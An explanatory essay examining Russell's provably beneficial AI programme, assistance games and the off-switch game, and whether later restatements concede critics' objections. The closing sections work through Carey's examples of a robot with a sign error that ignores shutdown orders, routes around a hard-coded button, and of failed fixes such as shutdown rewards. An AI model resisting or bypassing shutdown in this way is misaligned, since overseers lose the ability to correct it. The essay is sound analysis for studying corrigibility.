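# Do later statements of the provably beneficial AI programme concede the objections to assistance games?

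## What did the programme promise in 2019, and how does an assistance game work?

Provably beneficial AI is a research programme that aims to build machines that can be proved, under stated assumptions, to make people better off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, laid it out for general readers in 2019. He proposed that engineers stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal and instead build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from what people do. Russell and three Berkeley colleagues had worked out the mathematics three years earlier, as a game between a human and a robot.

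Critics answered that such machines could still refuse to shut down, or could misread or change people. Russell and his collaborators have restated the programme several times since, and Russell has called for "red lines", behaviours that developers must show their systems will never exhibit. Whether any of this concedes the critics' points depends on how strong the programme's original claims were. Those claims were more modest than its name suggests, and Russell had already admitted some of the difficulties in 2019.

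### The case against fixed objectives

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gave the name "standard model" to AI that receives a fixed, known objective and optimises it. Examples include a route planner that minimises travel time and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell pointed out that control theory, operations research, statistics and economics are all based on the same scheme, so his criticism of it applies well beyond AI.

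Somebody has to write the objective down, and outside a closed world such as a board game, people nearly always leave something out. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for the dirt it cleans up, its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. A more capable machine pursues the wrong goal more effectively rather than correcting this kind of mistake.

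It also has a reason to resist correction. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee doesn't need a survival instinct to disable its off switch, because disabling the switch makes it more likely that the coffee gets fetched.

The logician Moshe Vardi proposed giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell objected that the robot could leave the switch alone and dig a piranha-infested moat around it. He generalised this objection as the "loophole principle": if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that stop it, much as they have failed for thousands of years to write tax law without loopholes. His remedy was to remove the incentive. Red lines are also prohibitions, so this argument bears directly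 on whether the later call for them is a retreat.

Russell proposed three principles to replace the standard model. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. By "preferences" Russell meant anything a person might care about, from pizza toppings to the survival of the species. His earlier essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* used the word "values", which he dropped because readers thought he wanted to install a moral code of his own choosing.

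Under the first principle, the machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences. It learns about them only so far as learning helps it do that, and the principles don't require it to keep asking once learning stops helping. Quanta Magazine's 2020 report on the book was therefore wrong to say that the machines' only goal should be to learn more about our preferences.

In the preface, Russell wrote of ensuring that machines remain beneficial to humans "forever". He was more careful in the chapter on provably beneficial AI, where he called the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise". There he sketched the kind of theorem he hoped someone would eventually prove. It would show that a machine with specified components, learning algorithms and internal feedback will, with very high probability, behave in a way that is very close in value, for humans, to the best that any machine with the same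 computing power and physical abilities could achieve. The theorem would have to hold however intelligent the components became. He added that the field was a long way from proving anything like it for really intelligent machines in the real world.

### The game

The starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that works backwards from someone's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. As a recipe for helpful machines it has two flaws. A robot that watches its owner every morning and copies the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself. That is easy to fix, by tying the preferences to the owner. The other flaw is harder to fix. The technique treats the human as someone who goes about her business as if no robot were there, whereas a person with a robot to train will explain, demonstrate and point out mistakes. So Hadfield-Menell and colleagues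 made the human a player. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; Russell's book has the plainer name "assistance game". Formally it consists of

- a set S of states of the world, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
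- a set Θ of possible preferences, each labelled by a parameter θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and θ;
- a prior P₀, the initial probabilities over starting states and values of θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step both players choose an action, receive the same reward R, and observe each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

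The human "sees θ" only in the weak sense in which Russell uses "know". She acts as if she knows the reward function, just as English speakers can tell "cat" from "cut" without being able to state the acoustic rule. If she could write her preferences down, she could just program them in.

The robot learns by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. After the human takes action a,

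P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ).

The last factor is the robot's previous belief. The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that a human with preferences θ would do a. It encodes the robot's human model, which is its assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour. A mistake in either factor causes a mistake in the robot's conclusion.

According to Russell, uncertainty about the reward function changes nothing if the machine can never learn more about it. The machine does best by maximising the average of the possible reward functions, so it behaves exactly like a standard-model machine with that average as its fixed goal. In an assistance game, by contrast, evidence about θ keeps arriving during the game, and the robot can act in ways that let it arrive.

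### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper has a small worked example, and Russell later added dollar values to it. A human, whom Russell's book calls Harriet, needs office supplies. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet, and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ, meaning that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

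Russell's 2019 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, set θ at 0.49. This means Harriet slightly prefers staples, which she values at 51 cents, to the alternative, which she values at 49 cents. The robot responds to each of her moves with the best action given what the move reveals about her preferences.

| Harriet makes | Value of her items | Robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
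| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If Harriet were alone, she would make two staples. But when the robot is watching, making two staples suggests that she much prefers them, so the robot makes 90 staples, when 50 of each would have suited her better. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 2 cents at once but gains $4.10 in the next round, because her choice signals to the robot that she is nearly indifferent between the two.

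What Harriet's move means depends on her strategy, and her strategy depends on how the robot will read the move. Game theorists resolve this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. In this game, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) to Harriet, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. The two are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, the switch to paperclips comes at 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values Harriet makes one of each, and outside them she makes two of whichever she prefers. This code follows from the shared payoff, without anyone programming it into either player.

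Russell says that in this solution the robot acts just as it would if it knew Harriet's preferences exactly, and is therefore provably beneficial to her under the stated assumptions. This is very nearly right, but for θ between 0.444 and 0.446, and in the matching range on the other side of 0.5, the robot makes 90 of one item when 50 of each would be worth a few cents more.

Nearly all the gain comes from the robot learning from Harriet's move, even if she isn't trying to teach it. Averaged over the whole prior, the total value is $51.50 if the robot ignores her move and makes 50 of each item. It rises to $69.00 if the robot learns from her move while she acts as if alone. Deliberate signalling adds another 27 cents, and it matters only to people who are close to indifferent between the two items.

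The human also has to do the signalling. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that, in any game where the players share one payoff, a human who teaches and a robot that takes her behaviour at face value do better than a human who simply acts and a robot that expects to be taught. In the paperclips game at θ = 0.49, the first pair earns 51.00 and the second 46.92.

### The off switch

The off-switch game applies the same idea to the problem of control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) gives the robot three options. It can act at once and bypass human oversight, which gives the human a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, which gives the human a payoff of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and its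 goal is to maximise the human's payoff.

Russell gives the example of a robot assistant that is about to book Harriet an expensive hotel. The robot believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth +10 on average. If the robot waits for Harriet to decide, there is a 40 per cent chance that she dislikes the plan and stops it, for a value of 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she likes it, in which case its average value is +30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. The robot does better with its off switch working because Harriet presses it only when the plan is bad for her.

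Harriet never makes a mistake in that story. A simpler set of numbers shows what happens when she does. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and suppose the human gives the wrong order with probability e, so that she blocks a good action or lets a bad one through. Then

- acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10;
- waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e;
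- switching off is worth 0.

Take p of at least 0.5, so that the robot leans towards acting. Waiting beats acting when 10p − 10e is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to

e < 1 − p.

If the robot acts alone, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it waits for the human, the probability of a mistake is e. Either mistake means a loss of 10, so the robot leaves the decision to whichever of them is less likely to err.

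| p | Act at once | Wait, e = 0 | Wait, e = 0.05 | Robot waits only if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +2.0 | +6.0 | +5.5 | e < 0.4 |
| 0.99 | +9.8 | +9.9 | +9.4 | e < 0.01 |

At p = 0.6 the robot defers even to a very unreliable supervisor. At p = 0.99 it overrides any supervisor it expects to be wrong more than 1% of the time. Even with a perfect supervisor, the advantage of waiting falls from 4 at p = 0.6 to 0.1 at p = 0.99, where a small penalty for using the supervisor's time would be enough to cancel it. When e reaches 0.5, the supervisor's order carries no information, and waiting is worth exactly half as much as acting.

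The machine estimates both p and e itself, p from its prior and observations, and e from its model of the human. If it is 99 per cent sure of its plan and puts the human's error rate at 2 per cent, it will not defer to her, even if she actually errs only once in a thousand decisions and the plan is bad. Later sections use the condition e < 1 − p to work out the effects of particular errors in the machine's model.

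The general theorem concerns the case e = 0, where the human is rational, meaning that she permits the action exactly when U is at least 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the value of waiting minus the value of the best alternative, and they prove that Δ is never negative in this case. If the robot also gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only optimal choice. In the numbers above, Δ is the smaller of 10p and 10(1 − p), which is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A corollary shows that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never errs, and even then it only ties with the best alternative.

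Their second theorem allows for mistakes. It takes the robot's belief about U to be a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², and it gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her decisions follow what is good for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when her decisions more closely follow what is good for her. It has less reason to wait when its opinion is strong, and this effect is proportional to how often she would overrule it. The paper's main case is a "noisily rational" human, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. When the stakes are fixed at 10 either way, such a human has a constant e.

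The Berkeley researchers did not regard the loss of deference as a defect in itself. In their example, a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also did not think designers could make a robot safe by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

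### What the theorems take for granted

On the slides, Russell stated two theorems under the off-switch diagram without conditions: the robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off, and the robot is provably beneficial. The longer texts supply the conditions. In the earlier essay, Russell used "provably beneficial" to mean that the human's expected reward is higher with the robot available, whatever her actual reward function is. He claimed this only for some simple cases, under assumptions he called "reasonable (if not strictly true)". For example, in the off-switch game with a faultless human, if the robot waits, the human collects U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so having the robot around cannot make her worse off.

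The general theorems of 2016 are more modest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any assistance game can be recast as a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. They also prove that once the human has finished teaching and the robot works alone, it should act as if θ were equal to the average of its belief, and that in some games a human does better by teaching than by demonstrating the task as an expert would. None of these theorems guarantees safety. The second even implies that a robot working alone after the teaching is a standard-model machine again, with that average as its fixed objective.

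All three results hold inside the game as defined, and they depend heavily on its assumptions. The true θ comes from the same prior that the robot starts with, so the robot cannot have ruled it out in advance. θ is also static, so nothing that happens during play changes what the human wants. The recasting also assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies before the human learns θ, which the authors called clearly infeasible in reality. Two years later, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), from the same group, wrote in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the robot's computed policy was optimal only for a perfectly rational human. They relaxed that condition, provided the robot knows how the human's choices depend on the value of her options.

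The off-switch theorem also assumes that the game has a single decision and that the human's order is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the second assumption an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. They left the effects of a wrong model to future work.

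Russell acknowledged much of this in the book. He compared the rational human to the rigid beam of structural engineering. No real beam is perfectly rigid, but the calculation is still useful if the beam bends only a little. He thought his own idealisation was probably much worse, because people are not even close to rational. He also worked through an example in which the robot's prior excludes the truth. If the robot is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents, and she actually values them at 12, it will become increasingly sure that the answer is 25. It then behaves like the old machines with fixed objectives, pursuing the wrong goal without asking permission or giving her a chance to switch it off. He advised never ruling out anything that is logically possible. He conceded that this is hard when nobody can list everything people care about, and that he knew of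 no working example. He called the changeability of preferences "a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI".

By 2019 the programme had a definition, a few theorems about small games, and a list of admitted difficulties. Three objections concern difficulties that the definition assumes away. First, if the prior leaves out the truth, or the reward function contains a mistake, the machine may infer that the human is wrong to press the off switch and ignore her, as Ryan Carey argued with a set of counterexamples. Second, the machine needs a correct account of how people err to learn what they want from what they do, and nobody has one. Third, preferences can change, so a machine that aims to satisfy them may do so more easily by changing them first.

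## What have its proponents said since 2019, and what do they say is proved?

Russell has explained the programme in public at least six times since *Human Compatible* came out, and several of his collaborators have also given accounts of it. Any concession to the programme's critics should appear in these accounts. They agree closely on how an assistance game works but differ on what anyone has proved about it, and the differences depend more on the audience than on the date.

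### Six restatements

Russell gave the talk *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence* to an audience in Vienna on 8 September 2020. His slides listed the three principles and then described the game's "optimal solutions", which "defer to human, ask permission, allow self to be switched off". He wrote that improving the AI makes the outcome worse when a social media algorithm maximises clicks, but better under the new model. He ended the off-switch argument with "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial".

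Russell was more careful in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, whose newest references date from 2020. He wrote it for readers of the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, which calls for technology that follows human values. He mainly argued that people cannot spell those values out, so machines must respond to them "by their very constitution". He then listed three "basic results" about assistance games, one of which he stated with assumptions about the robot's prior.

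Russell reached his largest audience through the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement by CHAI, his own research centre at Berkeley. He set out the new model in the fourth lecture, which the BBC scheduled for 22 December (UKRI, *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives*, 2021). According to the summary on BBC Radio 4's *AI: A Future for Humans*, the new machines would be deferential, cautious and, "crucially, willing to be switched off".

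A few months later, Russell (2022) wrote *If We Succeed* for the general academic readers of *Daedalus*. The paper repeated the three results almost word for word and followed them with a much longer list of unsolved problems.

In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, a lecture at Berkeley, Russell (2023) objected to the word "alignment" because it suggests that engineers fit the machine to the human once and then let it go. He expected that machines would always be considerably uncertain about what people want. Russell (2024) gave the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* in July 2024 at a meeting for researchers held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. He called provably beneficial systems "the only option", but admitted that they were not ready to replace chatbots. He also argued for red lines.

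| Restatement | What Russell claimed | Condition he attached |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna slides, 2020 | Optimal solutions defer and allow shutdown; the robot is provably beneficial | None |
| Chapter for digital humanists | The robot's value to humans is non-negative; so is its incentive to allow shutdown | For value, the "support and bias" of the prior; for shutdown, that the robot is uncertain |
| Reith Lecture, 2021 | Machines would be deferential and willing to be switched off | None in the BBC's summary |
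| *If We Succeed*, 2022 | The same two results as in the chapter | The same as in the chapter |
| Berkeley lecture, 2023 | The robot has a positive incentive to allow shutdown | The robot is uncertain how the human will choose |
| FAR.AI talk, 2024 | People will be happy with the result | "Certain assumptions", which he did not name |

### What the conditions cover

Take the claim about value first. Russell credits it to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. None of that paper's theorems states it, but it follows quickly from the definition of the game. Suppose the robot can always do nothing and leave Harriet exactly where she would be without it. Then one pair of policies open to the players is for her to act as if alone while the robot stands idle. The best pair cannot be worse than that one, so

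max V(π_H, π_R) ≥ V(π_H as if alone, robot idle),

where V is the expected total reward and the maximum runs over all pairs of policies.

But V is an average over the robot's prior, so the inequality holds for real people only if the prior describes them accurately. If the robot in the hotel example cannot reach Harriet and has to decide alone, it books, because its prior puts the average gain at 10. If that prior describes its customers accurately, they gain 10 on average. If their true range is −60 to +40, rather than the prior's −40 to +60, they lose 10 on average. This error is the "bias" in Russell's condition. The "support" half covers the example of the paperclips at 12 cents, where the prior excludes the true value.

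Even with a perfect prior, a customer to whom the hotel is worth −35 ends up worse off. The general result is therefore weaker than the one for the off-switch game with a faultless human, in which nobody can lose. A robot that never does anything would also satisfy the general result, because its value is non-negative. When Russell used the phrase "happy with the result" in 2024, he made a stronger claim than the one he had made in print.

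In both the chapter and the essay, Russell wrote that a robot uncertain about human preferences "has a nonnegative incentive to allow itself to be switched off". He was right not to require an accurate prior for this claim, because the robot's incentive depends on what it believes. Even though its value depends on what Harriet really wants, a robot with false beliefs can still think it worthwhile to wait.

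Russell left out Harriet's reliability. In the earlier example with p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the robot is uncertain, yet its incentive to allow shutdown is −0.4. The result as he worded it is therefore false when the robot expects the human to err more often than it would itself. He added that the robot will "in general" defer. This is true if the phrase means "usually", as most non-mathematicians read it, but not if it means "in every case", as mathematicians often use it.

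The omission is stranger because Russell cites *The Off-Switch Game* both for the shutdown result and, a few lines earlier, as an example of how assistance games can allow for imperfectly rational humans. Both citations are fair, but the paper's theorem about erring humans is the one in which the incentive to allow shutdown can become negative. Russell does not mention this in the essay. He discusses irrationality shortly afterwards, but as an obstacle to learning what people want.

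The incentive is "positive" in the early 2019 slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), but "nonnegative" in the chapter and the essay. The change is an improvement, because a robot can be uncertain about Harriet's preferences and still gain nothing by asking. For example, it may be unsure whether a plan is worth 5 or 50 to her, but she would approve either way.

In 2023 Russell went back to "positive" but tightened the condition, requiring the robot to be uncertain about how the human will choose. This is exactly right for a faultless human, since she might choose either way only if the plan might be good or bad. It is not enough for a human who errs. At p = 0.99 and e = 0.05, the robot expects her to approve the plan with a probability of 94.1 per cent, so it is uncertain about her choice. But about five in six of her shutdown orders would be mistakes, and the robot still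 expects to do better by ignoring her.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of both 2016 papers, had already stated the missing condition publicly in a June interview with Filan (2021), who hosts AXRP, a podcast on existential risk from AI. He said that for a robot to have an incentive to accept oversight, it must be uncertain about the value of its actions and must know that the person's behaviour carries information about that value. In the off-switch game, this means that a shutdown order must be correlated with the plan being bad.

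Russell's remaining "basic result" is that the robot will "generally" avoid changing things if it doesn't know their value to people. In the 2019 slides, he reasoned that people have been acting on their preferences for a long time, so the present state of the world already reflects what they want. If a vase is still standing in a busy hallway, people have probably been taking care to walk round it. Russell hedged this argument on the slides, where non-interference is "(usually)" good because the world is "(roughly)" in the state produced by people acting on their preferences.

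Technical papers also omit conditions when summarising older work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, credits the 2016 and 2017 papers with showing that an optimal assistant "would avoid issues of misalignment to human values". Those papers contain no theorem that general. The 2026 paper states its own theorems carefully, however, specifying, for instance, that people's preferences may change over time but not in response to what happens in the game. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also claims without conditions, in its introductory discussion, that assistance games "remove incentives for deception".

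Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Rohin Shah and others, which they summarise as showing that an assistant can satisfy preferences better than traditional reward learning. A reward learner first infers what the person wants and then optimises for it. An assistant does both in the same game, so it can start on the parts of a job that suit every plausible preference and put off its questions until the answers matter. This is a good reason to prefer assistance to reward learning, but it does not show that either is safe when its model of the person is wrong.

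### A narrower claim from Hadfield-Menell

Hadfield-Menell's view of the theory was much more modest than the one in the Vienna slides. He told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building a system with current technology as the solution to an assistance game would not, on its own, meaningfully reduce existential risk. The machine would have to keep track of its uncertainty about what people want, and he thought existing methods of Bayesian inference could not do this for systems powerful enough to be dangerous. He took from the theory a research priority, which was to better estimate uncertainty about human utilities, and a rough picture of what a safe interaction would look like, but he did not think it explained how to build a safe system.

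Filan then raised a case that challenges the claim that optimal solutions defer. If the human can type, one optimal solution is for her to write down her whole reward function in an agreed code and leave the robot to do everything. The robot then has no further reason to consult her. Hadfield-Menell agreed that such solutions exist and called them incredibly brittle. If the robot decodes her preferences differently from how she encoded them, there is no limit to how badly it may behave, and with many codes a small error would make it minimise her utility. He said the designer then has a "preference specification specification problem".

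He contrasted this with a person who simply does the task while the robot learns from watching. She conveys less information, but the robot needs to assume only that people do roughly what they want. Her mistakes also tend to be smaller when more is at stake, which puts some limit on the damage, at least in theory. So the highest-scoring solution to the game can also be the one that depends most on the two players understanding each other perfectly, and the theorems about optimal play do not measure that dependence.

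Filan also asked whether it is realistic that the human knows θ. Hadfield-Menell gave two readings of θ. If it describes what would be good for her overall, in a moral philosopher's sense, it may well stay fixed, but its connection with her behaviour could be incredibly complicated. If it describes how she feels from day to day, her behaviour reveals it fairly well, but it changes. The basic game needs θ to be both easy to read from behaviour and stable. The objection about human error challenges the first requirement, and the objection about changing preferences challenges the second.

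### What the book had already admitted

Several passages in the restatements that look like concessions repeat points already made in *Human Compatible*. In 2023 Russell said that the robot stops leaving the choice to the human when it knows her preferences perfectly, then corrected himself, adding "or at least when it believes" it does. He had already written in the book that a robot that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring, and that this is harmless if its prior includes the truth but less so if not.

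Proponents also acknowledged human error early on. In the book, Russell said that the robot defers less to a Harriet who acts against her own interests, and that this is as it should be. The 2020 slides list "non-rational humans" as an extension of the theory, and in 2024 Russell called it "really important" to understand people's "sub-rationality".

As for changing preferences, he had included "more-or-less stable preferences" among what he called OWMAWGH ("otherwise we might as well go home") assumptions. He had also opened the book with social media algorithms that change their users' preferences to make them more predictable. The 2022 essay contains a similar worry about the new model, that a machine might mould a person's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. The essay is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the book already had a chapter on human complications, including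 plasticity.

The placement of some admissions did change. The book covered a prior that excludes the truth in a worked example, but the chapter and the essay made it part of the statement of a result, so readers who skip the discussion still see the condition.

The 2024 talk also goes beyond the book. Russell reported that researchers had begun to study games in which the players don't see the whole state of the world, and had found failures that don't occur in the original game. He said that the robot does not hide a mess where its owner can't see it, but that other failures do occur. He also hoped that many machines helping many people would not get in one another's way, and said that nobody had yet formulated or proved a theorem showing this.

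By 2024 he was demanding more of the proof than he had in the book. There he expected engineers to test a system in the real world once they trusted the assumptions behind its proof, though he warned that tests prove little about other circumstances. In a 2024 talk he said that if researchers do their job right, "we don't have to do any testing", because the systems will be safe by construction. He did not say what assumptions the proof would rest on.

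### How to classify a reply

From here on, each objection gets one of four verdicts:

- *Answered*: the proponents have an argument, theorem or experiment that removes the difficulty in the cases the critic described.
- *Accepted as a condition*: they say that the result holds only when the difficulty is absent.
- *Accepted as an open problem*: they say that the difficulty is real and that nobody has solved it.
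- *Left unmentioned*: they restate the result that the objection attacks, in a place where its conditions belong, and do not raise the difficulty.

Proponents can accept an objection as a condition or as an open problem. A condition limits what they claim to have proved, while an open problem may leave that claim unchanged and only add to future work. In *If We Succeed*, Russell treats human irrationality as an open problem for learning preferences but does not make it a condition of the shutdown result. Whether the proponents concede an objection can therefore depend on which claim it is applied to.

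An admission that Russell had already made in 2019 still counts as an acceptance, but it is no evidence that later criticism changed his mind. Hadfield-Menell's doubts show what a leading contributor to the theory believed in 2021, but Russell may or may not have shared them.

Silence needs the most care, because it is good evidence that a speaker rejects a point only if he would probably have mentioned it had he accepted it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance that he accepts the point starts at 50 per cent, and that he would never mention it if he rejected it. If he would leave a point he accepts out of nine popular lectures in ten, one lecture that omits it lowers the chance only to 47 per cent. If he would leave it out of only two technical papers in ten, one paper that omits it lowers the chance to 17 per cent. Silence in a technical paper is therefore stronger evidence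 of rejection than silence in a popular lecture.

Russell's record supports this. In Berkeley he skipped the proof of the off-switch result for lack of time, and at FAR.AI he skipped part of his material on open problems. The Vienna slides include no conditions, although he had devoted pages of a book to them a year earlier. Even the chapter doesn't reliably show what he left out on purpose. Its short list of open problems omits human irrationality, which the earlier book and the later essay both discuss, and Russell introduced the list by saying that there were too many problems to name them all.

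A missing caveat in the Reith Lecture or on a slide therefore doesn't count as "left unmentioned". That verdict applies only to a technical paper, or an essay that sets out the results together with their assumptions, and only if the text appeared after the objection. The shutdown result in *If We Succeed* meets that standard.

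## Does a machine with a wrong model still accept being switched off?

The off-switch theorems describe what a robot will do given its beliefs, but they don't cover the case where a programmer's mistake has made those beliefs wrong, which is when people most need the switch. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a series of small games in which a robot with one such mistake ignores an order to shut down. Ryan Carey was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents the work as a response to the off-switch game. The Berkeley researchers had already accepted the general point. Russell later wrote it into one of his results as a condition, but left it out of the result about shutdown.

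### A plus sign for a minus

Carey's simplest game gives the robot two options. The safe option is worth 1 to the human. The risky option is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot which option to take, but the robot decides whether to follow the order.

In 90 per cent of cases the programmers have given the robot the right formula. In the other 10 per cent they have written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot works with 2 + 52θ. The robot assigns zero probability to its formula being wrong. In both cases, it assumes that the human picks an order at random with some small probability ε, below 1 per cent, and otherwise gives the best order.

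A robot with the right formula treats an order to play safe as strong evidence that θ is 1, so it correctly plays safe. A robot with the wrong formula calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, depending on θ. Both are more than the safe option's value of 1, so it concludes that a sensible human would order the risky option whatever θ is. It therefore treats an order to play safe as one of the human's rare mistakes. Such a mistake is equally likely for both values of θ, so Bayes' rule leaves the robot's belief about θ unchanged, however often she repeats the order.

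Carey then adds a shutdown order, worth 0, which the human can give once the robot has started on the risky option. The order makes no difference, because the faulty robot treats it as a mistake too. Under the earlier condition, a robot waits only if e < 1 − p. This robot puts p at 1, so it overrides anyone it believes capable of error.

Carey's test is whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected payoff, and in this game she has none. In 5 per cent of cases θ is 1 and the formula is wrong, and she then loses 50 whatever she says, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. In the other 95 per cent she gains at most 2, which raises it by at most 1.9.

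The obvious repair is to hard-code the robot to shut down on request instead of letting it decide. Carey gives a strategy that is then worth 0.9 to the human, in which she always orders the safe option and orders shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one anyway. The human can do better still by using what she knows about θ and ordering the risky option when it is good for her.

| θ | Robot's formula | Probability | Her best result, robot decides about shutdown | Her best result, hard-coded shutdown |
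|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 0.45 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | wrong | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | right | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.05 | −50 | 0 |
| Average | | | −1.05 | 1.45 |

With no programming errors at all the average would be 1.50, so the hard-coded button recovers nearly everything that the sign error costs.

The result depends on the 10 per cent figure. If the sign error has probability q, the human's best average without a hard-coded button is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is positive when q is below about 6 per cent. But the loss of 50 is equally arbitrary, and with a larger loss, a much rarer error would make the average negative again. The mechanism, in which the robot explains away the order that should have corrected it, does carry over to other cases.

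### Getting round the button

The hard-coded button works only if the robot doesn't avoid it. Carey's next game adds a path to the risky payoff that bypasses the state in which the button operates. The faulty robot expects the human to press the button by mistake now and then, so it takes this path, and the game is again a losing one.

A large reward for shutting down would make a robot with a wrong formula shut down, but it would do the same to a robot whose formula is correct, so the human would get nothing from either.

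A subtler idea, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 under the name "utility indifference", is to give the robot, on shutdown, exactly the utility it would have expected from carrying on. In a simple version of this scheme, the robot accepts shutdown if going round the button would slightly reduce its utility. But if the detour would slightly increase its utility, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the loss of 50 recurs. Carey also considers keeping the robot indifferent at all times, but then its preferences no longer determine what it does. If designers broke the ties by having it defer to the human, it would defer whenever shutdown was an option, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

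Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already looked, in *Corrigibility*, for a utility function that would make a machine cooperate with its own shutdown. They proved that if the reward for shutdown is too low, the machine will give up some utility to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too high, the machine will give up some utility to get them to press it. In the second case, the machine might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into shutting it down.

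The same paper set out five conditions that such a utility function should meet. Carey uses the first four, and Nayebi (2026) restates all five.

| Condition | Carey's failure |
|---|---|
| The machine has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | The robot with the sign error ignores the order |
| It has no incentive to prevent the press | The robot with a hard-coded button goes round it |
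| It has no incentive to cause the press | The robot with a large reward for shutdown always shuts down |
| It builds only machines that also obey shutdown commands | Going round the button can stand for rebuilding itself without one |

The remaining condition is that the machine should otherwise pursue its normal goal. This rules out machines that are safe only because they do nothing.

According to MIRI's notice, Carey's scenarios violate the four conditions. Together they do, but no single robot in the paper violates all four. Only the failure to obey comes directly from an assistance game with a mistake in it. The other failures appear after Carey adds a hard-coded button or a reward for shutdown, neither of which is part of the programme Russell proposed. They show that the obvious patches don't work, but not that the original design fails in four ways.

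### Why the theorems do not help

Carey traces the failure to an assumption in the theorems. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a Berkeley paper that Russell co-wrote, provides his example. It shows that a robot that departs from its orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided that its beliefs about θ are those that correct reasoning from a correct prior would produce. The sign error violates this condition. The robot reasons faultlessly, but from the wrong formula, so more evidence does not bring it closer to the truth. Even telling it the true θ wouldn't help, since it would then be sure that the risky option was worth 54.

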